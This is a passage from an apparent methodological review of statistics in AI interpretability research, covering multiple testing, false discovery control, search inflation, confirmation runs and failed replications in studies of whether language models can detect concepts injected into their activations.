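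They applied the same idea to a 2026 study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, in which a prompt contradicts something the model knows, for example by claiming that the capital of France is Rome. The study measures how readily each answer can be decoded from the model's activations, sorts these measurements into three levels, and asks the model to predict the level. Singh and colleagues trained probes on the embeddings of just two names, such as "France" and "Rome". On a test set with equal numbers at each level, where guessing gives 33%, the results were:

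| Answer whose strength is predicted | Llama 3-70B | Probe | Gemma 3-27B | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own (Paris) | 47% | 49% | 45% | 53% |
| The prompt's (Rome) | 39% | 51% | 41% | 50% |

The comparison favours the probes, which learned from 450 examples, while the models had 30. It shows that the names contain enough information to reach this accuracy, but not that the models relied on the names. An input-only baseline can show that a task doesn't require access to internal states, but it can't show that a model lacks such access. Concept injection avoids this problem because the prompt is the same with and without an injection.

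### Testing thousands of features

Searching a large dictionary of features raises the same multiple-comparisons problem as the salmon study. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 features are related to sentiment. A test at p < 0.05 might detect 95 of them, along with about 495 unrelated features, so 84% of the findings would be false. A test at p < 0.001 might detect 80 related features and about 10 unrelated ones, so only 11% would be false.

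The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of false findings among all the reported ones. Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2020), in *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*, used it to test which parts of an input matter to a model's prediction. The usual way to control the FDR is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. The researcher sorts the p-values of m tests from smallest to largest, chooses a target rate q, and finds the largest k for which

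k-th smallest p-value ≤ k × q / m

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure counts the k features with the smallest p-values as findings. Its guarantee on the false discovery rate holds for independent tests and for many kinds of positive correlation between them. The stricter Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure covers any correlation.

Coarse p-values can make the procedure useless. P-values computed from 100 shuffles of the labels cannot fall below 0.0099. With 32,768 features and a target of 10%, the procedure would then report nothing unless at least 3,245 features reached that minimum.

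Knockoffs avoid computing a p-value for each feature. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied them to an SAE for Pythia-70M with 32,768 features. He kept the 512 most active features and recorded their activity on 4,096 sentences from film reviews. For each feature he generated a knockoff, an artificial copy that imitates its correlations with the other features but uses no information about sentiment. He then trained one classifier on all 1,024 variables and compared the weight of each feature with that of its knockoff:

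W = |weight of the feature| − |weight of its knockoff|

If a feature adds nothing to the prediction, W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of strongly negative values therefore estimates how many of the strongly positive ones are false. The method reports the features with W ≥ t, using the smallest threshold t for which

(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ q

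With q = 10%, the threshold was 0.158 and the method selected 129 features. The formula implies that at most 11 features scored below −0.158, since 12/129 is 9.3% and 13/129 is just over 10%.

Enkhbayar says researchers can report that at most 10% of the 129 findings are false, but the FDR is an average over repetitions of the procedure, so the false share of this particular list could be higher. The FDR guarantee also requires knockoffs that match the joint distribution of the features, and he generated them from a bell-curve model. SAE features are designed to be zero most of the time, and one of his top three was active on only 5.2% of inputs. A bell curve fits such a feature poorly, so the true error rate could differ from the 10% target.

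He also concludes that about 75% of the examined features carry no relevant signal, which doesn't follow. The method tests whether a feature improves the prediction when the classifier already has all the others, so two features that both track praise may each look redundant. Other features may have effects too weak to detect. Strongly negative values don't show that features are "misleading", as he suggests they do, because half of the irrelevant features should have negative values under this method.

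The selected features predict the sentiment labels that people gave to the sentences, but this does not show that Pythia uses those features. Replacing the human labels with the model's own output would not settle the question. Burns and colleagues point out that a network's output is a fixed function of its inputs, so almost any change to an input changes the output slightly. The standard knockoff null hypothesis would then be false for every feature. Their alternative replaces part of the input with plausible but uninformative content and tests whether the original output is surprisingly high by comparison.

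Changing the feature is a more direct test. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, selected features with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure and then switched them off. In one example, Gemma-2-9B completed a sentence about the language people speak in Turkey. Switching off the top-ranked of 39 selected features barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while switching off the 23rd raised it from 34.9% to 40.3%. They chose this example afterwards for illustration, but their wider tests support the same point. When switching off a feature changed the output, a linear probe correctly predicted the direction of the change in only 17–35% of cases, compared with 91–97% for the gradient, which measures how the output responds to tiny changes in the activations.

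The probe's rate is below 50% partly because it used only the last token, so it predicts no change when a feature is inactive there. The more general reason is that ordinary text moves activations in only some directions, while an intervention can push them in other directions, where correlations from ordinary text give no information about the response. FDR control limits how many of the selected correlations are spurious, but it doesn't test whether the features have the effects a researcher expects.

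### Stronger rivals than a random network

Well before the current work on SAEs, Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced control tasks, in which a probe must predict a random label assigned to each word. A probe that does well on such a task can memorise words, so its success on a real task is weak evidence about the network. For circuits, Shi and colleagues (2024) added hypothesis tests to criteria such as how faithfully a circuit reproduces the full model's output. Statistical methods for large searches are still immature. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of the field, lists multiple testing for circuit validation among the methods statisticians could develop.

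A fully random network is a weak rival for most claims about trained models. It can't write coherent answers, so it would score zero on Lindsey's concept-injection test, and beating it would show only that the test requires a working language model. *The Dead Salmons* also calls the correction of such artefacts a low bar and lists null models that keep more of the trained network:

- Giving one block of layers new random weights tests whether that block matters. A drop in the score could still come from general damage to the activations that later layers receive.
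- A partly trained checkpoint tests whether the effect needs the rest of training. Everything else the model learned in the meantime remains a possible explanation, including a better ability to follow instructions.
- A random rotation of the activations tests whether a finding depends on particular neurons or feature directions. It is no use against an ordinary linear probe, which can learn the rotated direction just as easily.

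Even a strong null model tests only one alternative at a time, and several explanations may beat it equally well. *The Dead Salmons* gives a minimal example. A network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, to two internal nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. When a circuit search switches off B, A alone still reproduces the output perfectly, and the same is true of B when A is switched off. The two circuits are equally simple and would both easily beat a random one, but neither describes the whole network.

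Different interventions can distinguish the candidate circuits. If a researcher sets A to 1 while X is 0, the real network outputs 1, but a circuit containing only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the circuit containing only A, so only the circuit with both nodes predicts every result. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidates.

*Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that a search can find a substantially different circuit when the examples of a concept are replaced with equivalent ones. A circuit can therefore outperform every random network on one set of examples and still depend on accidental features of that set. Repeating the search on new examples tests for this dependence directly, but adding more random networks does not.

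## How much does searching for a working setup inflate the result?

Lindsey's 20% is the highest rate among many settings, and a rate picked this way tends to be high partly by luck. How much it overstates the setting's true rate depends on how many settings the experimenter tried, how many trials they ran in each, and how much the true rates differ between settings.

### What an experimenter can adjust

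| Choice | What the studies did |
|---|---|
| Layer | Lederman and Mahowald tried 15 in Qwen3-235B and 8 in Llama 3.1 405B. Singh and colleagues tried 6 to 12, depending on the model |
| Strength | From 2 values to 9 |
| Prompt | Singh and colleagues ran two versions of each test, and *Mechanisms* compared seven |
| Concepts | Lists of 32, 50, 500 and 821 words |
| Token positions | Lindsey injected from just before "Trial 1" to the end of the answer. Singh and colleagues mostly injected only during the final question |
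| Judge | Claude Sonnet 4 for Lindsey, Claude 3 Haiku for Lederman and Mahowald |
| Incoherent answers | Failures for Lindsey, exclusions for Lederman and Mahowald, a separate "invalid" category for Singh and colleagues |
| Number of trials | Fixed in advance, or extended after a look at the results |

With 75 combinations of layer and strength, four prompts, two judges and two rules for incoherent answers, one model has 1,200 possible success rates. The best layer also depends on the measure. In Lederman and Mahowald's Qwen data, the hit rate peaks at layer 30 and the identification rate at layer 70.

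The problem can arise even if nobody computes all 1,200 rates. An experimenter who looks at the first results and then makes a sensible next choice is also searching. Statisticians call this the garden of forking paths. *Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026), a paper on how false positives arise in science, stresses that it usually happens without misconduct.

Weak effects lead to more searching than strong ones. An effect that appears 80% of the time will show up at most reasonable settings, so the experimenter can stop adjusting. If an effect reaches 20% at best, the first attempt may well find nothing. There could be no effect, the layer could be wrong or the injection could be too faint, and there is no theory for choosing the layer in advance, so it is sensible to try another setting. But experimenters usually stop searching once they get a positive result.

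### The best of 75 settings

Suppose an experimenter tests 15 layers at 5 strengths each, with 50 independent trials at every setting. If q is the chance that one setting reaches a given rate by luck, then

P(at least one of m settings reaches it) = 1 − (1 − q)ᵐ

Let the injection have no effect at all, with the model saying yes on 2% of trials at every setting. The chance of four or more yeses in 50 is 0.0178 at any one setting. Across all 75 it is

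1 − 0.9822⁷⁵ ≈ 0.74

So in about three quarters of such searches, the best setting shows a yes rate of 8% or more.

If the effect is real but modest, with a true rate of 10% at every setting, the chance of ten or more yeses in 50 is 0.0245 at one setting and about 0.84 for the best of 75 settings. A reported rate of 20% could therefore easily come from a model whose true rate is 10%.

| True rate at every setting | Average rate at the best of 75 settings |
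|---|---|
| 2% | 8% |
| 10% | 21% |
| 80% | 92% |

The search inflates weak effects most in relative terms. More trials per setting reduce this inflation because the observed rates then vary less by chance. With 500 trials at each setting and a true rate of 10%, the best observed rate would average about 13%.

Searching also weakens the evidence a result provides. Kamitani and Shirakawa measure evidence by a likelihood ratio, the probability of the result if the effect is real divided by its probability if it is not. Suppose a real effect would give a rate of at least 8% in nine experiments out of ten. At a setting chosen in advance, a rate that high is about 50 times as likely with an effect as without one (0.9/0.0178). When it is the best rate from 75 settings, it is at most 1.4 times as likely (1/0.74), which is almost no evidence.

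### When settings share their luck

Results at different settings are correlated because experimenters usually inject the same concepts at every setting. A list with many easy concepts raises all the rates together, so the search has fewer separate chances to find a high rate by chance alone. The table shows what happens if the 75 settings are equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

| Equivalent number of independent settings | True rate 2%, best shows 8% or more | True rate 10%, best shows 20% or more |
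|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 16% | 22% |
| 25 | 36% | 46% |
| 75 | 74% | 84% |

Moderate correlation between settings leaves most of the inflation in place. Suppose each concept is tried once per setting and is equally easy at every setting. A within-concept correlation of 0.4, which is realistic for Gemma3-27B, then makes the results of any two settings correlate at 0.4. This multiplies the average inflation by √(1 − 0.4), or about 0.77. A true rate of 10% would still produce a best observed rate of 18% or 19%.

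If every setting is tested on the same list and that list happens to be easy, the rate will be too high at every setting, and a rerun with the same list will repeat the error. An easy list can also produce high rates at neighbouring layers, so a smooth peak is less reassuring than it looks.

The inflation also depends on how much the true rates differ, because settings with no chance of producing the highest observed rate add nothing to it. But even a few similar settings can inflate the result. If only four settings work, each with a true rate of 15%, the highest observed rate among them will average about 20% with 50 trials per setting.

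### Two claims that need different evidence

A search can support the claim that injection affects the model's reports at some setting, but not, by itself, the claim that the model succeeds 20% of the time at the chosen setting.

Claiming that some setting works requires putting the controls through the same search. In the example with a 2% yes rate, the experimenter could run 3,750 control trials, divide them into 75 batches of 50, and pick the best batch. That batch would also show about 8%, so the apparent effect would disappear. Comparing the best injection batch with the average control batch would instead give 8% against 2%. Kamitani and Shirakawa say that negative controls in general must go through the whole analysis, including its selection rules.

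With concept injection, an experimenter could also search the same layers and strengths using random vectors. Lindsey did part of this when he increased the strength of random vectors until Opus 4.1 began to report them.

Luck in the search is a poor explanation for Lindsey's finding as a whole. Even if the false positive rate were 3.6%, the upper limit from his controls, a search of 75 settings would find one with at least ten yeses in 50 trials only about once in 1,300 searches. Luck is even less likely because his success criterion also requires the model to name the right concept.

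The 20% figure is less secure, though some of Lindsey's other results suggest that it is not far off. Strengths 2 and 4 did about equally well, so the result does not depend on one lucky strength. The prompt that let Opus 4.1 talk about a concept of its choice gave 9 successes in 50. If he ran that prompt at the layer and strength he had already chosen, it is close to a rerun, though the 95% interval is 9% to 31%. He also tested several categories of concepts at the chosen layer and strength 2, and found some successes in every category. The setting therefore works beyond the original word list, but the category rates differ and do not provide a corrected version of the 20%.

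His comparison of models is harder to interpret. He took each model's rate at its own best layer and strength, then subtracted a false positive rate that he had not selected by a search. This biases the difference upwards, probably by the largest proportion for models with weak effects. The bias matters little for the lead of Opus 4 and 4.1, but it could easily change the order of the other models.

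### Selecting settings because they work

Lederman and Mahowald kept an injection strength only if at least 5% of the answers were coherent at every layer and the hit rate reached 25% or more at some layer. For Llama 3.1 405B, they tried nine strengths, from 3 to 11, and kept strengths 7 to 10.

The second condition selects strengths by the result under study. This probably adds little inflation from luck, because each combination of layer and strength had 821 trials before exclusions. It mainly changes what the average describes. Suppose the four strengths they kept had a hit rate of 30% at some layer and the five they dropped had 5%. The average would be 30% over the kept strengths and 16% over all nine. Both averages are correct, but only the second describes the range of strengths they set out to test.

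Lederman and Mahowald state the rule openly, so readers can take it into account. They also disclose that they ran further controls mainly at layers and strengths where Qwen often reported injections in itself but rarely in another model. They chose these settings partly for a high rate on the detection question, so comparing that rate with the rates for false claims, such as having hands, somewhat favours detection. They rightly limit their conclusion to those layers.

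### Leaving out incoherent answers

Lederman and Mahowald exclude incoherent answers, nearly all of which come from injection trials because injection causes the incoherence. The remaining injection trials may also be unrepresentative. The strongest vectors may be both the easiest to detect and the most damaging to the answer, in which case the exclusion removes successes. It removes failures if the damaging vectors are instead the hardest to detect.

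Bounds show how large this uncertainty is. In the earlier example of 20 hits, 40 denials and 40 garbled answers, the hit rate was 20% if garbled answers counted as failures and 33% if they were excluded. Counting them all as successes would give 60%, which isn't plausible but is the upper limit.

Excluding incoherent answers also makes a search more prone to luck, because it leaves the harshest settings with the fewest answers. If the true rate is 10%, a setting with 50 coherent answers has a 2.5% chance of showing 20% or more, while a setting with 10 has a 26% chance. With 821 trials and a 5% floor on coherence, Lederman and Mahowald's smallest settings could contain about 41 coherent answers. Their highest identification rate for Qwen, 13.9%, occurs at layer 70, where coherence is dropping sharply. Layer 70 would have a lower rate if measured over all trials, and it might not be the best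 layer.

An experimenter can avoid most of these problems by using all trials to choose the setting and by reporting the coherent-only rate beside the overall rate. Lederman and Mahowald's denominator does include answers that deny introspection. Excluding those as well would have removed many failures and raised the hit rate.

### Deciding when to stop

Collecting data until the result looks good is a search over sample sizes. Suppose there is no effect, and an experimenter tests for one at p < 0.05 and stops as soon as a result is significant. The chance of a false finding is 5% with one test, about 14% with up to five equally spaced tests, and about 19% with up to ten.

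Stopping early also biases the rate. In the extreme case, the experimenter runs trials until the first success and reports 1 divided by the number of trials. If the true rate is p, the average reported rate is

−p × ln(p) / (1 − p)

If the true success rate is 10% and the experimenter stops at the first success, dividing successes by trials gives an average estimate of 25.6%. The bias shrinks quickly when the experimenter waits for more successes. If the experimenter had decided to stop at the tenth success and it came on trial 50, an unbiased estimate would be 9/49, or 18.4%, instead of 10/50, or 20%.

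Fixing the number of trials in advance avoids the problem. An experimenter who wants the option to stop early can instead use a stricter threshold at each look, about p < 0.016 for five looks. This controls false findings, but the rate observed when the experiment stops still tends to be too high.

Researchers who adjust layers and prompts until the effect appears should count all the settings they tried, including those whose failures they attributed to bugs.

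### Running the chosen setting again

The most direct remedy is a confirmation run. The experimenter fixes every setting in advance, including the layer, strength, prompt, judge, exclusion rule and number of trials, then runs the experiment on new concepts and collects new answers. The rate from this run is an ordinary estimate, however long the search was.

Singh and colleagues searched up to 60 combinations of layer and strength per model, with 500 answers for each, and chose the one at which the model was most accurate. They then reran that setting with 250 answers per concept. The new answers remove the effect of lucky sampling in the search, but the rerun appears to use the same 32 concepts. Gemma-3-27B's hit rate of 10.9% in the two-answer test has a standard deviation of 24.2 points across concepts, so even with 8,000 answers, its standard error for new concepts would be 24.2/√32,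 or about 4.3 points.

Their search also shows why the full grid matters. The published list of strengths for Gemma is 1, 2, 4 and 8, but the strength selected in the two-answer test is 2.5, so either this is a misprint or the search included strengths not on the list. Six of their ten searches selected layer 2, the lowest they tested, so an earlier layer might have done better.

The researchers' main conclusion is that models can't distinguish an injection from a manipulated prompt, and they argue this after testing each model at the setting where it was most accurate. The search strengthens that conclusion, because a failure at the best setting is stronger evidence than a failure at an arbitrary one. Searching also doesn't always produce an effect. Qwen2.5-72B reported no injections in the two-answer test even at its selected setting.

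A full confirmation run takes far fewer trials than a search. If the rate in the search is 20%, the experimenter should plan for a lower one. With a true rate of 15%, testing 200 new concepts once each gives a 95% interval of about ±5 points. Adding 200 control trials brings the total to 400, about a tenth of the 3,750 injection trials in the original grid. The main drawback is that a confirmation set can be used only once. If the run fails and the experimenter adjusts the prompt and retries the same concepts, those concepts have become part of the search.

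*Mechanisms* contains a small example of this inflation. The team trained a vector on 400 concepts to make Gemma3-27B report injections more often, then tested it on another 100 to guard against overfitting. But the largest gain, 74.7 percentage points, is again a maximum, taken across layers tested on those same 100 concepts. The inflation is probably small because the vector helped at many layers, but testing the best layer on a third set of concepts would have removed it.

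Researchers with a large existing dataset can split it. Lederman and Mahowald could choose the best layer and strength using half of their 821 concepts and measure the rate on the other half, without running the model again. Each half gives a noisier estimate than the full set, but swapping the halves and averaging the two results recovers some of the lost precision.

Fresh data also protect against circular analysis, in which researchers use the same results to choose what to study and then as evidence about it. Suppose a model detects each concept with probability 20%. An experimenter tests each of 50 concepts once, keeps the ten that the model detected, and calls them the concepts it can detect. Their detection rate is 100% in the original data but will be about 20% in a new run.

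A biased measure can also inflate a result. Kamitani and Shirakawa describe a reanalysis of a study that reconstructed images from brain activity. The reconstructions looked quite different from the real images, yet a test identified the right image about 75% of the time, where chance was 50%, because it used the same features that the method had optimised. Performance was near chance on pixel correlation, an independent measure. The reanalysis is a preprint by a group that includes Kamitani and Shirakawa, so it is not an independent check, but the mechanism is easy to follow. Correcting for the number of tests would not remove this bias, because it comes from the measure.

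### Preregistration

In a preregistration, researchers publish their hypothesis, settings and analysis before they collect the data, which lets others tell a search from a confirmation run. Researchers can still explore if they label it as exploration. None of the four injection studies in the table above presents its main rates as the result of a preregistered test.

The usual drawback of preregistration is inflexibility. If the plan specifies a judge that turns out to misread many answers, the researchers must report both the planned analysis and the better one. Preregistration is also easier to abuse in interpretability, because anyone with access to an open model can run 50 injection trials before registering the plan. A clinical trial takes years, so it is hard to run one secretly beforehand. The registration is more convincing if the data could not have existed at the time, for example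 because the plan covers a model not yet released, or because a public random draw will choose the concepts after registration.

### Correcting for the search

When a confirmation run is impossible, a permutation test can show whether the best setting is better than luck would produce. The experimenter needs a control trial to match each injection trial and proceeds as follows:

1. Compute the hit rate minus the false positive rate at every setting, and record the largest difference.
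2. For each concept, toss a coin. On heads, swap the labels "injection" and "control" for that concept at all settings together.
3. Find the largest difference again, which may now be at another setting.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times, and count how often the shuffled maximum is at least as large as the original.

Every shuffle repeats the search, so the test compares the best observed result with the best result from each shuffle. Swapping each concept at all settings together preserves the correlation between settings. This requires more control trials. In the example with a known yes rate of 2%, the best of 75 independent settings would need a yes rate of 12% (six yeses in 50) to be significant at the 5% level, while a single setting chosen in advance would need 8%.

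Holm's correction is simpler and identifies which settings work. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/75, the next with 0.05/74, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. With no false positives in 100 control trials, the best setting would need seven hits in 50 to pass, compared with three for a setting fixed in advance. Ten hits in 50 would pass even if the search had covered 5,000 settings. Holm's correction is valid no matter how the settings are correlated, but stricter than necessary when the correlation is strong.

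Both methods test whether an effect exists, and neither corrects the inflated rate. For that, the whole grid is useful. If the settings really differed only by luck, the variance of their rates would be about p̄(1 − p̄)/n, where p̄ is the average rate and n the number of trials per setting. Any excess reflects real differences. A rough correction pulls the best rate towards the average:

corrected rate = average + (1 − luck variance / observed variance) × (best − average)

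Suppose the rates in a grid average 10%, the best is 22%, and their standard deviation is 6 points. With 50 trials per setting, luck alone would give a standard deviation of 4.2 points, which accounts for half the observed variance. The correction therefore moves the best rate halfway back to the average, to 16%. The formula assumes that the true rates are spread roughly evenly around their average, so it works less well for a grid with one sharp peak. Publishing the grid takes little effort and lets readers make this correction themselves.

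### Fixing the judge

A judge gives the experimenter something else to search over, because small changes in its instructions can turn failures into successes. The experimenter should therefore freeze the judge and its instructions before the confirmation run, and then have people grade a sample of the answers without knowing which trials had an injection.

The human grades make it possible to estimate how the judge's mistakes affect the rate. If H is the true success rate, s the share of real successes that the judge accepts and e the share of failures that it wrongly accepts, then

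observed rate = H × s + (1 − H) × e

With an observed rate of 20% and s = 90%, the true rate is 20.5% if e is 2%, but only 12.5% if e is 10%. Clean control trials aren't enough to estimate e, because their answers are usually plain denials, which are easy to grade, while injection produces answers that mention the concept without clearly reporting anything. The human sample should therefore include many failed injection trials. If people check 100 of them and find no wrongly accepted answers, e is probably below 3%.

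### Reporting every prompt

*Mechanisms* reports all seven of the prompts it compared, including those that worked badly:

| Prompt | What it changes | Result in Gemma3-27B and Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing | Moderate hit rate, no false positives |
| Alternative | Invites the model to discuss another concept if it detects nothing | Moderate hit rate, no false positives |
| Sceptical | Claims that only 20% of trials have an injection, when 50% do, and asks for caution | Moderate hit rate, no false positives |
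| Anti-reward | Rewards detection but penalises any mention of a concept | Moderate hit rate, no false positives |
| Structured | Demands a rigid yes-or-no format | Detection suppressed in Gemma but not in Qwen |
| Hints | Describes what an injection might be like | More false positives, fewer hits |
| Unprompted | Does not mention injections | More false positives, fewer hits |

A paper would make detection look insensitive to wording if it showed only the first four prompts, and like an artefact if it showed only the last two. The full set is more informative than either subset. For instance, the anti-reward prompt counts against the idea that the model claims to detect something just so it can talk about the concept.

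The team did the same with six dialogue formats for Gemma. Detection still worked, at a lower rate and with no false positives, when they reversed the roles of user and assistant, removed the roles, or left out the model's usual formatting. Two formats that turned the exchange into a story or gave the speakers names produced false positives.

Even so, the paper's abstract describes 0% false positives "across diverse prompts and dialogue formats", which leaves out two of the seven prompts and two of the six formats. The team also used the same layer and strength for every prompt, and probably chose them using the original one, which would give that prompt an advantage in the comparison. Some of the weaker prompts might do better with their own settings, but a separate search for each prompt would inflate all seven rates, and each rate would then need its own confirmation run.

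## What does a failed replication show?

When a second team repeats an experiment and finds nothing, the obvious conclusion is that the first team made a mistake. That conclusion is risky for an effect that appears in one trial out of five at best. A null result can arise in at least four ways:

- The original result was wrong, because of luck, a missing control or a scoring error.
- The original model shows the effect and the new one doesn't.
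- The new model shows the effect too, but the replication used too few trials, too few concepts or unsuitable settings.
- The replication measured something else, for example by applying a stricter criterion or a different intervention.

Outside researchers can't directly test Lindsey's result, because injecting a vector requires access to a model's activations and Anthropic doesn't release the weights of its Claude models. Replications therefore have to use other models. A null result in another model is evidence against the claim that language models in general detect injections, but it doesn't contradict Lindsey's data on Opus 4.1.

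### No successes in 400 trials

An independent researcher tried to reproduce Lindsey's result in Llama 3.1 405B, chosen as the closest open match to Opus in scale and training. The researcher injected two concepts that had worked in Opus, "love" and text in capital letters, at layer 84 of 126. Each concept was tested at strengths 5, 10, 12, 15 and 18 with two versions of the prompt, and each combination was run 20 times, for a total of 400 trials. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers against Lindsey's four conditions. No answer met all four, and there were no false positives in 80 control trials.

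At low strengths, Llama's answers were coherent but did not mention the concept, and at high strengths they repeated it in the middle of nonsense. The change came at a strength of about 11 for capital letters and somewhat lower for love. The researcher then tried more strengths around that point, and layers 70, 90 and 100, but found no successes.

Lindsey's own effect disappears at most settings, so the fair comparison is with the best setting. The replication had only 40 trials at each strength under the original prompt, 20 for each concept. With 0 successes in 40 trials, the upper limit on the success rate is 8.8%. Pooling all 400 trials would lower the limit to 0.9%, but that assumes every trial was equally likely to succeed.

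For these two concepts, Llama's failures are enough to exclude a success rate like the one in Opus. If Llama had succeeded 20% of the time on both at one of the tested strengths, the chance of 40 failures in a row would have been about 1 in 7,500. A lower rate remains possible. Gemma3-27B named the right concept on 4.6% of trials at strength 2, and at that rate 40 independent trials would all fail about 15% of the time.

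For concepts in general, the null is much weaker, because it covers only two. Suppose that Llama does succeed on 20% of trials, averaged over all concepts, and that an experimenter draws concepts at random. The chance of finding no success in 40 trials depends on how the successes are divided:

| How the 20% is divided among concepts | Two concepts, 20 trials each | 40 concepts, one trial each |
|---|---|---|
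| Every concept succeeds 20% of the time | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Rates vary, with a within-concept correlation of 0.4 | 15% | 0.01% |
| A fifth of concepts always succeed, the rest never | 64% | 0.01% |

The same 40 trials spread over 40 concepts would have ruled out an average of 20% in every row. The researcher did not choose the two concepts at random, and they might be better candidates than average because they worked in Opus. But Opus did best on abstract nouns while Gemma did well on garlic and scorpions, so success in one model is a poor predictor of success in another. The researcher accepts that both concepts may be hard for Llama.

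The steering strengths may also have been unsuitable. Lederman and Mahowald tried strengths 3 to 11 in the same model and kept 7 to 10. Only one of the five strengths used in the null result falls in that range. The strengths are comparable only if the two sets of steering vectors have similar lengths, which nobody has checked.

The researcher gives two technical caveats. To fit the model on rented hardware, they stored each weight in 8 bits, and the coarser rounding could disturb the activations enough to hide a delicate effect. They also injected the vectors with different code from Anthropic's, and a small difference in the code could matter.

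They tentatively conclude that Lindsey's effect comes from Anthropic's particular training at the scale of its largest models. But the null result supports several other explanations equally well. Opus and Llama differ in training data, architecture and probably size, and the two experiments differ in numerical precision, code and choice of concepts. Gemma's rare successes also show that a model can detect and name an injection without Anthropic's training.

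### Could the experiment have found the effect?

A known positive is a system that definitely has the effect. If an experiment finds nothing there either, the experiment is faulty. In the Llama study, the nonsense about capital letters shows that the vectors reached the model, but not that the procedure could have detected a genuine report. Running the same code on Gemma3-27B would have been a good check, because its average hit rate of 38% should produce about 15 hits in 40 trials on 40 concepts.

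Ferrara made a positive control by training a copy of Qwen2.5-7B on 800 examples, half of them with an intervention. He then tested it on 100 interventions that were not in its training data. The model made no errors, which shows that his questions, answer-reading software and scoring can detect a report when a model makes one.

This check has two limits. First, an effect of 100% against 0% is easy to find, so finding it doesn't show that the experiment has enough trials to find one of 5%. A weaker known positive, such as a model trained to report only one intervention in 20, would test this directly. Second, Ferrara's known positive learned to report only one kind of intervention, in which he replaced the activations of the first three tokens with a random direction. His main experiments also used other kinds, which the check doesn't cover.

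The intervention might also have left no trace for the model to report. Ferrara tested this by training linear probes on two models' activations at layer 16, where he had intervened. The probes correctly classified 95.8% of 48 held-out examples in Qwen2.5-7B and 75.0% in Mistral-7B, and none of 200 refits with shuffled labels did as well. Probes trained on layers 20 and 24 made no errors in either model.

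So the trace survives into later layers, and Ferrara concludes that the failure lies between the internal state and the verbal report. But the probes do not show that the model uses the trace. A network with random weights would probably pass on much of it too, since later layers compute their activations from earlier ones. The probes also learned from 144 labelled examples, while the models had to answer without any.

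### How to show that an effect is small

A non-significant difference isn't evidence that there is no effect. For Gemma-2-9B, Ferrara reports a d-prime of 0.531 and an AUROC of 0.511 from 88 pairs of trials. Those figures match two reports on the intervention trials and none on the controls. With these counts, Fisher's test gives p = 0.25, far from significant, but the true hit rate could still be as high as 8%.

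An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. It starts by assuming that the effect is large enough to matter and asks whether the data can reject that:

1. Choose a margin δ, the smallest effect that would matter.
2. Test whether the data reject an effect of +δ or more.
3. Test whether they reject an effect of −δ or less.
4. Conclude that the effect lies between −δ and +δ only if both tests reject. The p-value is the larger of the two.

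With too few trials, the uncertainty is large and the test fails, so an experimenter can't establish equivalence by running a weak experiment.

In Ferrara's largest experiment, each pair consisted of an intervention trial and a control trial on the same benchmark question. Over 11,216 pairs, the AUROC was about 0.5007, or 0.07 percentage points above chance. His published p-values imply a standard error of roughly 0.0215 points. For a margin of 0.15 points, the two tests are

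(0.15 − 0.07) / 0.0215 ≈ 3.7, so p ≈ 0.0001

(0.07 + 0.15) / 0.0215 ≈ 10, so p is practically zero

Both tests reject their null hypotheses, which means the effect is smaller than 0.15 points. With a margin of 0.10 points, the first ratio falls to 1.4 and p rises to 0.08, so the data can't exclude an effect of that size.

Ferrara calculated the smallest margins that the data support instead of fixing one in advance. These are 0.11 points at the 5% level and 0.15 at a much stricter one. Readers can compare these bounds with whatever size they care about. For yes-or-no answers, the AUROC moves by half the difference between the hit rate and the false positive rate, so the 0.15-point bound allows a difference of at most 0.3 points, compared with 20 points for Lindsey's rates of 20% and 0%.

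The bound covers only two models, Qwen2.5-7B with 7,570 pairs and Mistral-7B with 3,646, although the paper's conclusion states it alongside a claim about eight models. The comparison of all eight uses only 508 pairs. Four of the models contributed 86 to 94 pairs each, enough to make a hit rate 20 points above the false positive rate hard to miss. Qwen2.5-0.5B and a DeepSeek model contributed only 10 and 12 because most of their answers were unreadable, so the experiment shows very little about them.

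The paper is inconsistent about the number of models. Most of the text gives eight, but one table's caption and an appendix give nine. Ferrara excluded a ninth model, Qwen3-14B, after only 5 of its 384 trials gave a readable answer, and some of the paper's counts seem to predate that decision. The reported 216 evaluations fit nine models (9 × 12 benchmarks × 2 timings), while the 3,072 measurements fit eight (8 × 12 × 2 × 16). The mismatch doesn't affect the equivalence bound.

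### When the answer never changes

A model that answers "no" on every trial has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 and a standard error of zero. An equivalence test would then give the tightest possible bound, but only because the model's answers never vary.

Ferrara's two main models come close to this. In the comparison of all eight models, Qwen2.5-7B never reported a change on either kind of trial, while Mistral-7B reported one on 94.9% of intervention trials and 89.5% of controls. The standard error in the larger experiment is so small because the two answers in a pair almost never differed. They differed in only about 23 of 11,216 pairs, assuming the pairs were independent. With the same number of pairs, a model that answered at random would have produced a bound of about 0.6 points at the 5% level instead of 0.11.

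So the bound is correct and useful for anyone who plans to ask these models this question in this way. It is much weaker evidence about what the models could report if asked differently. Ferrara similarly says that a zero-width interval in some of his smaller comparisons reflects a lack of variation and not a precise zero.

The bound also depends on how he treats unreadable answers. He drops any pair that contains one. Counting unreadable answers as reports of no change instead moves the pooled d-prime from 0.004 to −0.122, because interventions made answers unreadable more often. By a rough conversion, that puts the AUROC about 2 points below chance, far outside the published bound. Neither result suggests that the models detected anything, but the choice of scoring rule shifts the AUROC by far more than the precision of 0.15 points.

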